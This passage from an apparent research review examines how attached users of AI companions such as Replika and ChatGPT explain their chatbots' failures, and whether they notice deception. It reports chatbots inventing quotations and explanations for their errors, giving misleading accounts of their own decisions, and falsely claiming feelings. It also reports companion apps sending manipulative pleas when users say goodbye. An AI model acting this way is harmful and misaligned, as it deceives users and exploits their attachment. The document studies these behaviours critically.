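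People often help make such explanations convincing. In an older experiment, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel told participants that they were testing a new form of psychotherapy. They asked yes-or-no questions about personal matters and received answers chosen at random. The participants treated the answers as advice and often explained what the therapist had meant by them. An attached user who receives an answer in her companion's voice, with details from her life, has much more to interpret than Garfinkel's participants did.

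The thesis can't show how often chatbots invent explanations. Erdal found 19 of the 24 conversations by searching for chatbots that apologised twice in a row, so apologies were bound to be common. Erdal also filtered out conversations with a lot of toxic content, such as erotic role-play, which probably removed many of the users most like those on companion apps. The thesis is better evidence of what these exchanges look like than of how attached users respond to them.

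One of the six users found a better test than asking the chatbot why it had made a mistake. The chatbot had quoted a passage from the ancient Greek writer Pausanias that the user couldn't find on the page it had linked to. The user asked for the full text of that section, which was already on the page. The chatbot produced a longer version of the same invented quotation, and the user wrote nothing more. The open question suggested earlier for the user whose companion forgot the funeral works the same way. A wrong answer won't tell her why her companion forgot, but it will show that the information isn't available to the model, whatever reason the chatbot gives.

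### How accurately language models describe themselves

Current models' explanations of their own answers contain real information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made simple decisions, such as whether a patient probably had heart disease, and explained them. A second model then predicted, with and without seeing the explanation, what the first would decide about a patient who differed in only one or two respects. An explanation that described how the first model really made its decision should have improved the prediction.

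The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each explanation delivered. Suppose, as an illustration, that the second model predicts correctly 70 percent of the time without explanations and 76 percent with them. The gain is then

(0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.20,

or 20 percent of the improvement that perfect prediction would bring. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. Their own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even when those other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

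But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five models making predictions to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, saying it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which was inconsistent with that sensible-sounding principle.

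Training seems to affect how well models describe themselves. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained models to predict how they would respond if their input were different. The models' behaviour drifted during this training, and their self-descriptions came to match the new behaviour more closely than they matched the fixed answers in the training data. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a self-report as introspection only if it matches the model's behaviour and has the same internal cause. In its experiments, models learned a new behaviour long before they could describe it accurately. A company that trains a companion chatbot to be more affectionate could therefore change the chatbot's behaviour without enabling it to describe the change.

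*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical of models' explanations, which it considers unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It warns that the explanation for a wrong answer may still be coherent and misleading, partly because of sycophancy. This is compatible with what Mayne and colleagues found, because an explanation can help someone predict a model's decisions without describing how the model reached them. *From Plausible to Actionable* also advises against treating a single explanation as definitive, since models don't answer the same way every time. A user could regenerate her companion's answer a few times and compare the reasons. If the reasons conflict, most of them must be wrong or incomplete, but agreement may only mean that the persona makes one kind of reason very likely.

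None of these studies tested companions that had forgotten something or turned cold. A model deciding about heart disease has all the facts about the patient in its input, but many companion failures have causes outside the model, such as software that dropped a message, a filter that replaced a reply or a company that switched to another model. Even perfect introspection wouldn't reveal those causes unless the software added a record of them to the input. A model should be better able to explain a reply that came from its persona, because the persona instructions are in its input.

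A chatbot can also describe correctly how language models work without being able to explain why it wrote a particular reply. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI regularly asked her companion, Wren, about the code and probabilities behind its answers, and found that this made her love Wren more. Wren could draw on the many descriptions of language models in its training text. If she had asked why Wren was distant one day, it could have used those descriptions to list possible causes, but not to identify the right one.

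### Which apologies people prefer

People tend to like it when a chatbot explains an error, which gives companies a reason to build chatbots that do so. In the main experiment of *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people read conversations between a chatbot and a woman called Alice. The chatbot suggested careers based on gender stereotypes, invented a research paper or got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants then chose between two apologies at a time. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an empathic one acknowledged how the error might have affected Alice, and an explanatory one gave a cause, such as a mistake about time zones.

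People preferred explanatory apologies overall and when the chatbot got a reservation time wrong. They preferred empathic apologies when it gave stereotyped advice, and had no clear preference when it invented a paper. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, but about 12 percent of those who rejected one said it made excuses or shifted the blame. The chatbot had attributed its stereotyped advice to biases in its training data, which is a reasonable mechanical explanation. A user who feels hurt by her companion may likewise see a true statement about filters or memory as an evasion.

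Participants who enjoyed chatting casually with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, while those who wanted to understand and control chatbots were more likely to choose explanatory ones. Attached users might well want both. Theo's answer about the funeral would offer both, because it expresses concern and gives a reason. However, the experiment did not test an apology in which the chatbot blamed its own feelings.

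People who attributed less agency to chatbots, such as the ability to think or understand feelings, were also more likely to prefer empathic apologies. Preferring an empathic apology is therefore poor evidence that someone believes the chatbot feels sorry.

The researchers wrote all the apologies themselves, and in every conversation the chatbot then corrected its mistake. Participants never had to decide whether an explanation was true. They judged errors that had happened to a fictional woman, and the researchers had not selected participants for being attached to a chatbot.

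### How Replika users tell their companion from the company

Other people can explain a machine's failure before the machine says anything. Erdal mentions a study of a family playing with Cozmo, a toy robot. When Cozmo failed to return a fist bump, one person explained to the others, "he doesn't want to". On online forums, explanations like this can reach thousands of people at once.

Rocha (2025), in *We Share an Unbreakable Bond*, analysed how users of Replika's 79,000-member Reddit forum jointly made sense of their companions. She found that a Replika seemed most real to them when its writing was informal and particular to them. They took typos, slang, exaggeration and jokes as signs of a person. Linguistic anthropologists call this iconization, which means treating features of speech as if they came from the speaker's inner nature.

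A typo in a message from a Replika could make the companion seem more alive. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI could be fond of faulty pictures too. One received an anniversary picture in which her companion had two left arms and the word "happy" was misspelled, and she called it "the most perfect AI fever dream".

Some of what users found human in Replika's messages came from the users themselves. Replika could copy a user's typing style, including extra letters, as in "yesssss", and capitals for emphasis, so a user who saw a kindred spirit in its messages was partly seeing her own habits.

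Users contrasted this informal voice with a formal one that they attributed to the company, Luka. They had good grounds, since certain words could trigger Replika's prewritten scripts. When one user wrote "I hate your creators very much" during an emotional conversation, the tone of the next reply changed abruptly. The user posted it under the title "Propaganda from Luka". Forum members taught one another to recognise these scripts, avoid the words that triggered them and help a Replika "snap out" of them. Few people would have worked this out from a single companion's replies.

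But many users combined this explanation with one about the chatbot's mental state. After Luka restricted erotic role-play in 2023, one member asked others not to berate their Replikas for "nanny messages" that came from the filters. Another reassured her Replika that it wasn't at fault, because a filter was rewriting its messages. The user who had complained of propaganda was disgusted to see their Replika frustrated at "trying to be normal" while the company cut it off. Reissman's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, an article about Rocha's research from the University of Pennsylvania, adds that users urged one another to be gentle with their Replikas, as if the chatbots were in distress.

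This advice corrected users' mistaken belief that their Replika had chosen to reject them. It also encouraged role-taking, because users now had an innocent companion to comfort, and its grateful replies would seem to confirm that it had been suffering behind the filter.

Users can't reliably tell from tone who or what produced a message. A language model can write formally when its user does, as in Rocha's example from a conversation about heartbreak. Luka could also have written scripts full of slang, which users would have had trouble noticing. Identifying the source may be even harder when a model writes its own refusals. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, a man who had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT recalled that after a model change "she" would start answering, "Well, we can't talk about that right now". He blamed OpenAI, but someone unaware of the change could easily have thought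 that she was avoiding the subject.

Rocha read public posts and did not interview users or count how many held each view. The posts are strong evidence of how the explanations work and how users pass them on, but the people who commented may have been more devoted to their companions, or angrier with Luka, than those who only read the forum.

### Preserving a companion's voice on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

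Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI share methods for keeping a companion's writing style stable. One advised asking the companion to describe its own style once, saving the description, and putting it into ChatGPT's custom instructions whenever the style drifted. The member called this description the companion's "voice DNA". The method makes technical sense because the saved text becomes part of the model's input in every new chat. The name suggests an inborn trait, although the user can edit the description like any other text.

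Another member told people to correct the companion when it sounded wrong and praise it when it sounded right, adding, "Do it enough, and it learns." This can work while the corrections and praise remain in the context window or a stored memory, but a user who believes the companion has changed permanently may be shocked when it returns to its old manner in a new chat.

One user deliberately built moods into a companion. Before they talked, she had a random number generated for each item on a list that included the companion's mood, health, hunger and sleep quality. If this companion wrote a flat reply after a low number for sleep, "She slept badly" would be a fair description of the instructions behind the reply, though it would be a guess about any other companion.

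*My Boyfriend is AI* collected the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. Software sorted them into six themes and then into narrower topics, which a language model named and researchers checked. Each topic's percentage is its share of one theme, although the paper labels it a percentage of "all discussions". For example, the four topics within the ChatGPT theme add up to 100 percent. The table converts some of these figures into shares of the whole collection.

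| Topic | Percentage in the paper | Theme it is a share of | Approximate number of posts | Share of all 1,506 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failures and troubleshooting | 16.30% | Relationships with ChatGPT (276 posts) | 45 | 3.0% |
| Personalising a companion, including its "voice" | 25.00% | Relationships with ChatGPT (276 posts) | 69 | 4.6% |
| Preserving a companion through updates | 22.22% | Model updates and loss (252 posts) | 56 | 3.7% |
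| Rupture and grief after an update | 26.98% | Model updates and loss (252 posts) | 68 | 4.5% |

Troubleshooting therefore made up about 3 percent of the collection, not 16 percent. The share on the whole forum may be higher, because the researchers could retrieve only the top-ranked posts, and a question about a bug probably gets fewer votes than a picture of a couple.

The posts often mix the two kinds of explanation. One user wrote that "the chat glitched" and that it deleted most of a deep conversation, then added that her companion, Lior, "has no memory left". She first blames the software, then describes what has happened to Lior. *"Death" of a Chatbot* describes a user who similarly talked with an "AI bestie" about "upgrading her memory", as though the memory belonged to the companion rather than the platform.

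To get through updates, one member recommended keeping logs of important conversations, writing custom instructions, retelling shared stories and creating a small daily ritual. The first three can put lost information back into the model's input, but the member thought that "real continuity" lay in the ritual. Someone who follows all four pieces of advice and gets her companion back can't tell which worked, and may credit the ritual.

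### How common technical explanations are

Chang and colleagues found far more technical discussion in Reddit posts about romance with AI. Technical issues were the largest of their five groups of posts, with 1,022 of 3,292 (31 percent). Another 26 percent concerned platform governance, such as filters and rules about sexual content. Five forums about Replika and Character.AI supplied almost 94 percent of the posts, so the result is weak evidence about people whose companions run on ChatGPT.

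The 31 percent also includes people who had trouble logging in, wanted a refund or hoped for better voices, so it isn't the share of users who explained a failure mechanically. Software assigned each post to a single topic, so a post could count as technical and still describe the companion as a person. One man who asked how to make his wife on Replika more lifelike called her "sometimes spacey" because she repeated herself and forgot things. He explained her failures by her personality but was looking for a technical way to improve her.

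Mechanical explanations also appeared in posts outside the technical group. One user who could no longer kiss a companion asked whether the platform had strengthened its filter that month. Another had created a character who suddenly refused to let the user's character leave his house, and wondered whether this was "because i put possessive as one of his traits". That was a good guess, and the user could easily have tested it by editing the trait.

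Chang and colleagues conclude that users often blamed infrastructure when a relationship went wrong, but users also interpreted memory loss as indifference and filters as rejection. A few suspected that human moderators were shaping the chatbot's replies during the conversation. Newcomers could find all of these explanations on the forums and adopt any of them.

The odds that a post was technical rose by about 19 percent a year, while the odds that it concerned risky or unwanted behaviour fell by about 41 percent a year. Users may have learned to think more about software, but the mix of forums also changed, since all the posts from 2017 came from one Replika forum, and companies changed their products more visibly in later years.

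### When forum advice corrects a mental explanation

A forum is most useful when it shows a user that the same thing has happened to other people, which suggests a shared cause. This relieved the Replika user described earlier who felt hated. But people whose companions haven't changed have little reason to post, so a forum can make an ordinary bad reply look like the result of an update.

Advice can also correct a user's belief that her companion's mental state caused a failure, if it includes a test that could prove the belief wrong, such as editing the persona. A user who is advised to reassure her companion learns much less, because the companion will probably thank her whatever caused the failure.

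Support from other users can confirm a mental explanation even when nobody intends it to. More than a quarter of the posts in *My Boyfriend is AI* sought validation from the community. Telling a grieving user that her companion still loves her is kind, and a lecture on context windows might seem cruel. But the kind reply leaves the cause of the failure unexamined and may discourage others from raising it.

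Forum rules affect which explanations people can discuss. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of whether AI is sentient because its moderators think it derails the community. The ban may stop members from encouraging one another to believe that their companions are conscious and held captive, but it also makes that belief harder to challenge there. Members can still describe their companions as drifting, forgetting and coming back.

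It isn't clear how often advice changes anyone's mind. About 91 percent of the people whose posts Chang and colleagues analyzed posted only once, so their posts can't show what they believed after reading the replies. Researchers could ask people to explain a failure when they first post about it and again a week later, then compare those who received mechanical advice with those who received only sympathy. Even then, the people who received mechanical advice may be the ones who had asked a technical question.

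## Whether users mean these explanations literally

People say a car refuses to start without believing it has made a decision. A user who writes "Theo is sulking" about her AI companion may likewise be joking, using shorthand for a change she can't describe technically, or being polite among people who love their own companions. Most evidence about attached users is what they wrote on a forum or told a researcher, and the same sentence can express a firm belief or none at all. If users mostly speak figuratively, explanations that refer to the AI's thoughts or feelings are less likely to stop them from finding the real cause of a failure.

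### Belief, pretence and switching between them

Suppose a user has told her AI companion that her mother died, and it later asks how her mother is. The user explains that he is too upset to face the subject. If she means this literally, she will act on it, for example by giving him time. If she is pretending, she knows the software has lost her message but prefers a story in which her partner is grieving. She may also do both, comforting the companion at night and editing its memory file in the morning, without deciding which description is right.

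Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that could explain why someone says a chatbot is conscious. Most could also explain statements about its mood. Some speakers don't treat the statement as true. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a forum member may want to show loyalty to the group. Peters compares such displays of loyalty to US conservatives calling Obama the Antichrist, apparently to show support for their side. Companies can also hint that a chatbot has feelings to attract customers. Replika's makers advertised it as an empathetic friend, while another page on their site said it was not sentient.

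Other attitudes involve more commitment. A user can imagine that her companion has feelings while believing that it has none. She can also adopt the idea as a working assumption, treating the chatbot kindly in case it can suffer, without judging that it does. Peters also borrows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's notion of in-between belief, which applies when someone's sincere statements conflict with her automatic reactions, so that she neither clearly believes something nor clearly doesn't. Some users fully believe that their chatbot is conscious. A newcomer who meets a very humanlike chatbot may reasonably conclude this, and change her mind when she learns more. Other believers explain away any evidence against their view, in extreme cases to the point of delusion.

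Some philosophers think that users are normally pretending. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe. Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* describes a similar argument by Tom Roberts of the University of Exeter. Roberts points out that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory and don't worry that it is lonely while they are away. That is probably true of most chatbot users, but some of the Replika users studied by Laestadius and colleagues felt guilty about neglecting or deleting their chatbots.

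*Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that talking about a chatbot's mind can also be a useful shorthand for predicting its replies. A user can say "She goes quiet when I talk about my ex" for this purpose without believing that the chatbot has a mind.

### Attached users who deny that a chatbot is a person

*Digital Companionship* surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers asked whether any existing AI or robot was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. About 28 percent of Replika users said yes, compared with 9 percent of ChatGPT users. Most Replika users therefore did not think any AI was sentient yet, although most treated their Replika as a friend.

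Replika users rated their own chatbot higher than ChatGPT users did, by 1.31 standard deviations for love, 1.09 for sentience and 0.62 for whether it was a person. The smaller gap for personhood than for love suggests that people can love a chatbot without considering it a person, but group averages don't show how many individuals do.

The researchers also interviewed 15 people from each group. They use the term "bounded personhood" for strong attachment to a chatbot whose human qualities the user doubts or denies. About half of the Replika users they interviewed thought its humanlike qualities were genuine, and the rest were unsure. One man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her. He called her "like a person but better", though he said he was "not ready" to believe she truly had thoughts and emotions.

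Most participants said their conversations felt real at the time, but that when they thought about it, the chatbot couldn't really be a person. Their answers to a question about the chatbot's feelings could therefore depend on whether a researcher asked during a conversation or afterwards.

One woman had nightmares after her Replika introduced sexualised violence into a role-play. She said that when Replikas say hurtful things, she reminds herself that "this is not them" but "programming they don't control". She explained the hurtful messages mechanically but still spoke of her Replika as someone separate from its programming. She also backed up its chats at least once a month because she felt she owed it that as the partner with a body.

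### Science fiction and grocery shopping

*Wild dreams and small routines* (Depounti and Natale, 2025) is based on interviews in late 2023 with 20 women who used Replika every day. Many described it in terms of science fiction or the supernatural. Cynthia (all names are pseudonyms) considered her Replika a new species, based on a theory of parallel dimensions. She didn't know whether the theory was true but "would like it to be true". Hilda wondered whether an alien or a spiritual being was behind her connection with her Replika.

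Participants also used Replika for ordinary things. When Julie couldn't find paneer in a shop, her Replika suggested tofu. Melissa found mopping the floor more fun with hers, and she enjoyed hearing about its job, which she knew was fictional. Others logged in every day to collect the app's virtual coins.

Depounti and Natale explain this combination with the Italian theorist Peppino Ortoleva's idea of a "low-intensity myth", a story that touches on deep questions without requiring firm belief. They compare it to horoscopes, which people can follow without considering themselves believers in astrology. The idea fits Cynthia well but María less well. María rejected other people's claims that Replika had no sentience and insisted that she was "not delusional", so she seems to have meant what she said literally.

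Replika had begun telling users that it was an AI without feelings, a notice meant to prevent misunderstandings. Cynthia, one of the users interviewed, took it as a sign that Replikas had feelings but were forced to deny them, which Depounti and Natale class as a conspiracy theory. She believed her own Replika had suffered when the company introduced filters in February 2023, but allowed that it might have invented the pain, since Replikas were "very good at that".

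Shanae thought that her Replika had emotions in 2020 and that updates later removed them. "He's just an AI now," she said. This sounds like a literal belief that feelings are a feature a company can remove. But pretence could also explain it, because it is hard to sustain make-believe with a chatbot that keeps saying it feels nothing.

The women had volunteered through online Replika communities, and the researchers relied on their accounts, with no logs of their behaviour. The study shows that some devoted users hold both kinds of view, but not how many.

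### Surveys of belief in chatbot consciousness

*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) surveyed 300 US residents and found that about two-thirds attributed at least some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. People who used it more often tended to attribute more consciousness to it. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* summarised the result as "Most people say yes", which is a much stronger claim than that most people allow for the possibility.

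A smaller survey has the same problem. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) asked 123 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI could experience consciousness. Only 11 chose 1, "completely unlikely", and the researchers concluded that most respondents believed in the possibility. But that majority includes people who chose 2, who were mainly expressing doubt. The question also came at the end of a survey about consciousness in AI, which may have made the idea seem more plausible.

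Other questions come closer to how users talk about companions. In May 2026, Elon University polled 1,000 US adults who used AI for social or emotional purposes. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that 36 percent agreed that AI cares about their well-being and 43 percent that it understands them as a person. But one respondent wrote that AI "doesn't care about me" and was "good at making me feel like it does". Someone with that view might agree or disagree that AI cares, depending on how literally they took the question. The poll also included anyone who had used AI to entertain themselves, so many respondents probably weren't attached to it. Only 4 percent said that their chatbot sometimes hurt their feelings.

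The link between use and belief doesn't show which comes first. Long, fluent conversations may persuade people that ChatGPT is conscious, or people who already suspect that it is conscious may enjoy talking to it more. Enthusiasm for technology could also lead to both the use and the belief. None of these surveys asked people to explain a malfunction, and someone who thinks ChatGPT may have experiences can still blame the software when it forgets her name.

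### What different kinds of evidence show

Each way of studying users captures something different about what they believe.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness as evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Explanations that users give one another without a researcher asking | People write for an audience and adopt its way of talking |
| App reviews | How people describe a fault when they complain or warn others | Reviews are short, and angry customers are more likely to write them |
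| Interviews | Whether someone holds several views, and what she means by a phrase | Volunteers may be unusually devoted, and questions can suggest answers |
| Surveys | How common an answer is in a particular group | Respondents can agree with a statement without meaning it literally |
| Experiments | What makes people's answers change | The failure is often imagined, or the machine is new to them |
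| Chat logs | What the user and the chatbot wrote in private, and in what order | Sincere belief and role-play can look the same |

Selection can distort the results in either direction. A Replika forum attracts people who enjoy talking about Replikas as persons, while the negative reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues studied came largely from people who had rejected the app. Comparing the two groups is therefore weak evidence of how a typical attached user thinks.

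Interviewers can also prompt the beliefs they want to study. *Digital Companionship* asked participants about sentience and autonomy. A participant who had never wondered whether her chatbot was sentient would have had to form an opinion on the spot, and might have reported it as something she had long believed. Asking "What happened when it forgot?" before asking about feelings would reduce this problem.

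Chat logs would show whether users also talk about a chatbot's feelings when no other person is watching. They are hard to obtain because the conversations are private, and people who know a researcher will read their chats may write differently. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient in all but one participant's logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, it was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. A belief that a user describes to an interviewer as her own may therefore have started with the chatbot. The study concerned people with delusions, so it can't show how often this happens to other users.

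### Behaviour that could separate belief from pretence

A user who apologises to her companion in private isn't trying to please a forum, but she still may not believe she has hurt it. People also cry alone over novels they know are fiction. She may also be apologising out of habit. Most participants in *Digital Companionship* said things like "please" and "thank you" to their chatbots even while using them for tasks. One man said he treated ChatGPT well for his own sake, because he thought mistreating it would eventually lead him to mistreat people.

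Refusing to reset or delete a companion is stronger evidence that users mean these explanations literally, because they may have to give up something by refusing, such as a chatbot that works properly. But one ChatGPT user in the study doubted that it was alive and would still hesitate to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it". A user might also refuse only because she doesn't want to lose years of conversations.

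Users' willingness to reset a companion is also hard to interpret. Another woman asked her Replika whether, if he loved her unconditionally, he should advise her to delete the app. He replied that he wanted a holiday of a week or two. Heartbroken, she pleaded for forgiveness and then erased the conversation from his memory. She seems to have switched between treating him as a person and treating him as software, rather than steadily believing or steadily pretending. But someone who fully believed in his feelings might also have erased the conversation to spare him a painful memory.

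A better test would use a situation in which belief and pretence lead to different predictions. The forgotten funeral is one, because a companion can be too upset to discuss the funeral only if he remembers it. Researchers could pay users for correctly predicting whether the chatbot can answer an open question about what happened. A user who is only pretending that the companion is grieving should bet that the chatbot can't answer, while one who believes the grief is real has more reason to bet that it can.

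The bet would be an imperfect test, because a user who believes her explanation might expect her companion to hide what he knows. Researchers could also let her choose only one remedy, restoring the missing message or giving him a week to recover. No published study appears to have tried either test with attached users. The repairs Danisan's participants made can't replace such a test, because people also repeat lost facts to forgetful friends.

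### Whether attachment or the inclination comes first

No study appears to show that attachment causes people to give mental explanations. *Digital Companionship* reports that Replika users felt more love for their chatbot and attributed more mind to it, which might suggest such an effect, but they also scored higher on a general tendency to anthropomorphise machines and on the belief that artificial beings can contain a spirit. The survey measured everything at the same time, so it can't show whether they chose Replika because they were already inclined to see minds in machines or whether using Replika strengthened that inclination.

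In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. On the first day, before participants knew their task, they rated how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to. In the Replika group, those who wanted these things more went on to see the chatbot as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness had almost no correlation with seeing it as humanlike (0.03). Epley's theory connects anthropomorphism with the need for company, but a person can be lonely without wanting to talk to anyone at that moment.

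Participants who already thought of AI as having agency, or who had positive attitudes towards robots, also saw Replika as more humanlike. These results suggest that some of the inclination to see a chatbot as humanlike exists before any bond with it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two groups but didn't assign the wish for company, so the study doesn't establish that this wish caused the inclination. Chatting may also have affected the wish, since the Replika group reported more of it than the word-game group after one and two weeks, though not at the start or the end.

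The trial also gives some support to the objection that people don't mean these things literally. Participants attributed some mental states even to the word games, perhaps because they thought of the games as opponents. Few participants could have believed a crossword was conscious, so the ratings must partly reflect something weaker than belief.

To test whether attachment matters, researchers could randomly give people a companion that encourages closeness or one that doesn't, wait several weeks, and then have both companions forget the same harmless fact. If users of the first companion gave more mental explanations, attachment might be the reason, but so might the companion's design. Kadambi and colleagues found that people consider warmer models more humanlike, so a companion designed to encourage closeness could prompt mental explanations even from users who never became attached.

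## Effects on noticing deception

Attributing a chatbot's behavior to thoughts or feelings can make deception harder to notice because it supplies an innocent motive. If a companion chatbot begs its user not to log off, she may think it is lonely and never ask whether the company gains from her staying. But a user who thinks a chatbot has motives can also suspect that they are bad, and so become more alert to deception. Researchers have measured how often companion apps send manipulative messages and how people react to them, but few of the people they studied were attached to the chatbot in question.

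### What there is to detect

When a chatbot writes that it misses the user, ate lunch or is a person, it falsely claims to have feelings or be human. Such claims can be false even if nobody intended them to be, and they deceive only users who believe them. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* warns that people who do believe them may trust, empathise with or invest in their companions on false grounds.

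A companion AI can be designed to manipulate users without telling them anything false. For example, when a user says goodbye, it may say it has one more thing to tell her, and then tell her. Checking facts won't expose this. The user has to notice that the message works against her own wishes, and she may need to see it many times before she suspects a pattern.

When a company changes the model without telling users, it can mislead them by omission. The user believes she is talking to the same model as yesterday, even though every sentence she receives may be true. Unless the product labels the switch, her evidence for it is that the replies differ from earlier ones.

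Attachment could therefore help users notice some kinds of deception and make others harder to notice. Someone who has exchanged thousands of messages with a companion knows its usual voice and may notice a new model within a few lines. The same person may have heard the companion plead with her to stay so often that she considers the pleading part of its character.

### Truth bias between partners

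Truth bias is the tendency to believe what one is told. *Electronic Deception* traces the idea to the communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks, who proposed in 1986 that closeness strengthens it. In their model, partners who know each other well grow confident that they could spot a lie, which leads them to presume honesty and therefore miss lies.

Strangers have a truth bias too. According to the National Communication Association, people believe others more often than not, whether or not the others are honest. They correctly tell truths from lies about 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and police officers do no better than students.

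How much a truth bias costs depends on how often other people lie. Imagine a listener who can't tell truth from lies at all and simply believes 70 percent of what she hears. She is right about 70 percent of true statements and 30 percent of false ones. If half the statements are false, she is right half the time. If only a tenth are false, her accuracy rises to

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66,

or 66 percent, although she has no more skill than before. Timothy Levine, Hee Sun Park and McCornack called this difference in accuracy between truths and lies the veracity effect. Trust works well with a partner who rarely lies, and badly with a chatbot that often writes things that aren't so.

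No study appears to have tested whether attached users show truth bias towards their chatbots. Such a test would give users true and false statements from their own companions and record which they believed. Truth bias may not carry over to chatbots, because McCornack and Parks wrote about people who think they can read a partner's behaviour, while many chatbot users expect chatbots to make some things up. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, suggest that users in trusting, dependent relationships with chatbots may struggle to tell when to doubt a reply. They cite anecdotes and surveys taken at a single point in time, and acknowledge that direct causal evidence is limited.

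Closeness doesn't always stop people from scrutinizing each other. McCornack and Levine studied dating couples in 1990 and found that, under some conditions, suspicion made people better at detecting a partner's lies. An attached user who becomes suspicious might likewise use her knowledge of the companion to spot deception. She might also start to doubt everything it writes, in which case she would catch more deception without getting better at telling which statements are deceptive.

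### Separating trust from ability

Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell two things apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before raising an alarm.

Two hypothetical users each read a mix of manipulative and ordinary messages and flag the ones they find manipulative. The watchful user flags 69 percent of the manipulative messages and 31 percent of the ordinary ones. The more trusting user flags 50 percent and 16 percent. The trusting user misses more manipulation, so she may seem worse at spotting it.

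Sensitivity, written d′, compares the two rates:

d′ = z(manipulative messages flagged) − z(ordinary messages flagged).

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 percent into 0, 69 percent into about 0.5, 31 percent into about −0.5 and 16 percent into about −1. The criterion, c, is the average of a user's two z values with the sign reversed, so a higher number means she needs more evidence.

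| | Watchful user | Trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages flagged | 69% | 50% |
| Ordinary messages flagged | 31% | 16% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of flags that are right, if 10 percent of messages are manipulative | 20% | 26% |

The two users are equally good at telling manipulative messages from the others, but the trusting one needs more evidence before she objects. When manipulation is rare, her objections are right more often. Flagging fewer messages doesn't necessarily mean she is worse at detecting manipulation, but it does leave her less protected, because she lets half of the manipulative messages pass.

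Another user might flag 50 percent of the manipulative messages and 31 percent of the ordinary ones. Her d′ would be only 0.5, so she really would be worse at telling them apart. A researcher who counted only the manipulative messages that people caught would give her the same score as the trusting user.

Explaining a companion's behavior by its mental state could affect a user's criterion for calling it manipulative or her sensitivity to manipulation. A user who has decided that her companion is insecure may want stronger evidence before she calls its pleading manipulative, which raises her criterion. If the explanation also stops her from noticing that the pleading starts only when she tries to leave, her sensitivity falls.

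### Manipulative replies to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which signals to the software that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a farewell in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent of conversations in two other collections. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

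The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app and, after four exchanges, sent a goodbye supplied by the researchers. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's next message was manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of 1,000 replies were manipulative: 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. No human users took part in these conversations, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells".

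The manipulative replies most often suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss out on, or described holding the user back by force. The apps sent these messages to brand-new users, so the tactics don't depend on a long relationship.

The audit doesn't establish why the apps sent these pleas. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive character could produce such pleas even if the company has no rule about goodbyes. The difference between apps may partly reflect which characters are popular on each.

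To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or with one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a goodbye and its reply, then rated the reply and the fictional company behind it.

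| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Negative reactions among people who wrote back | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 0.23 | Not examined | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 4% | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 33% | 74 |
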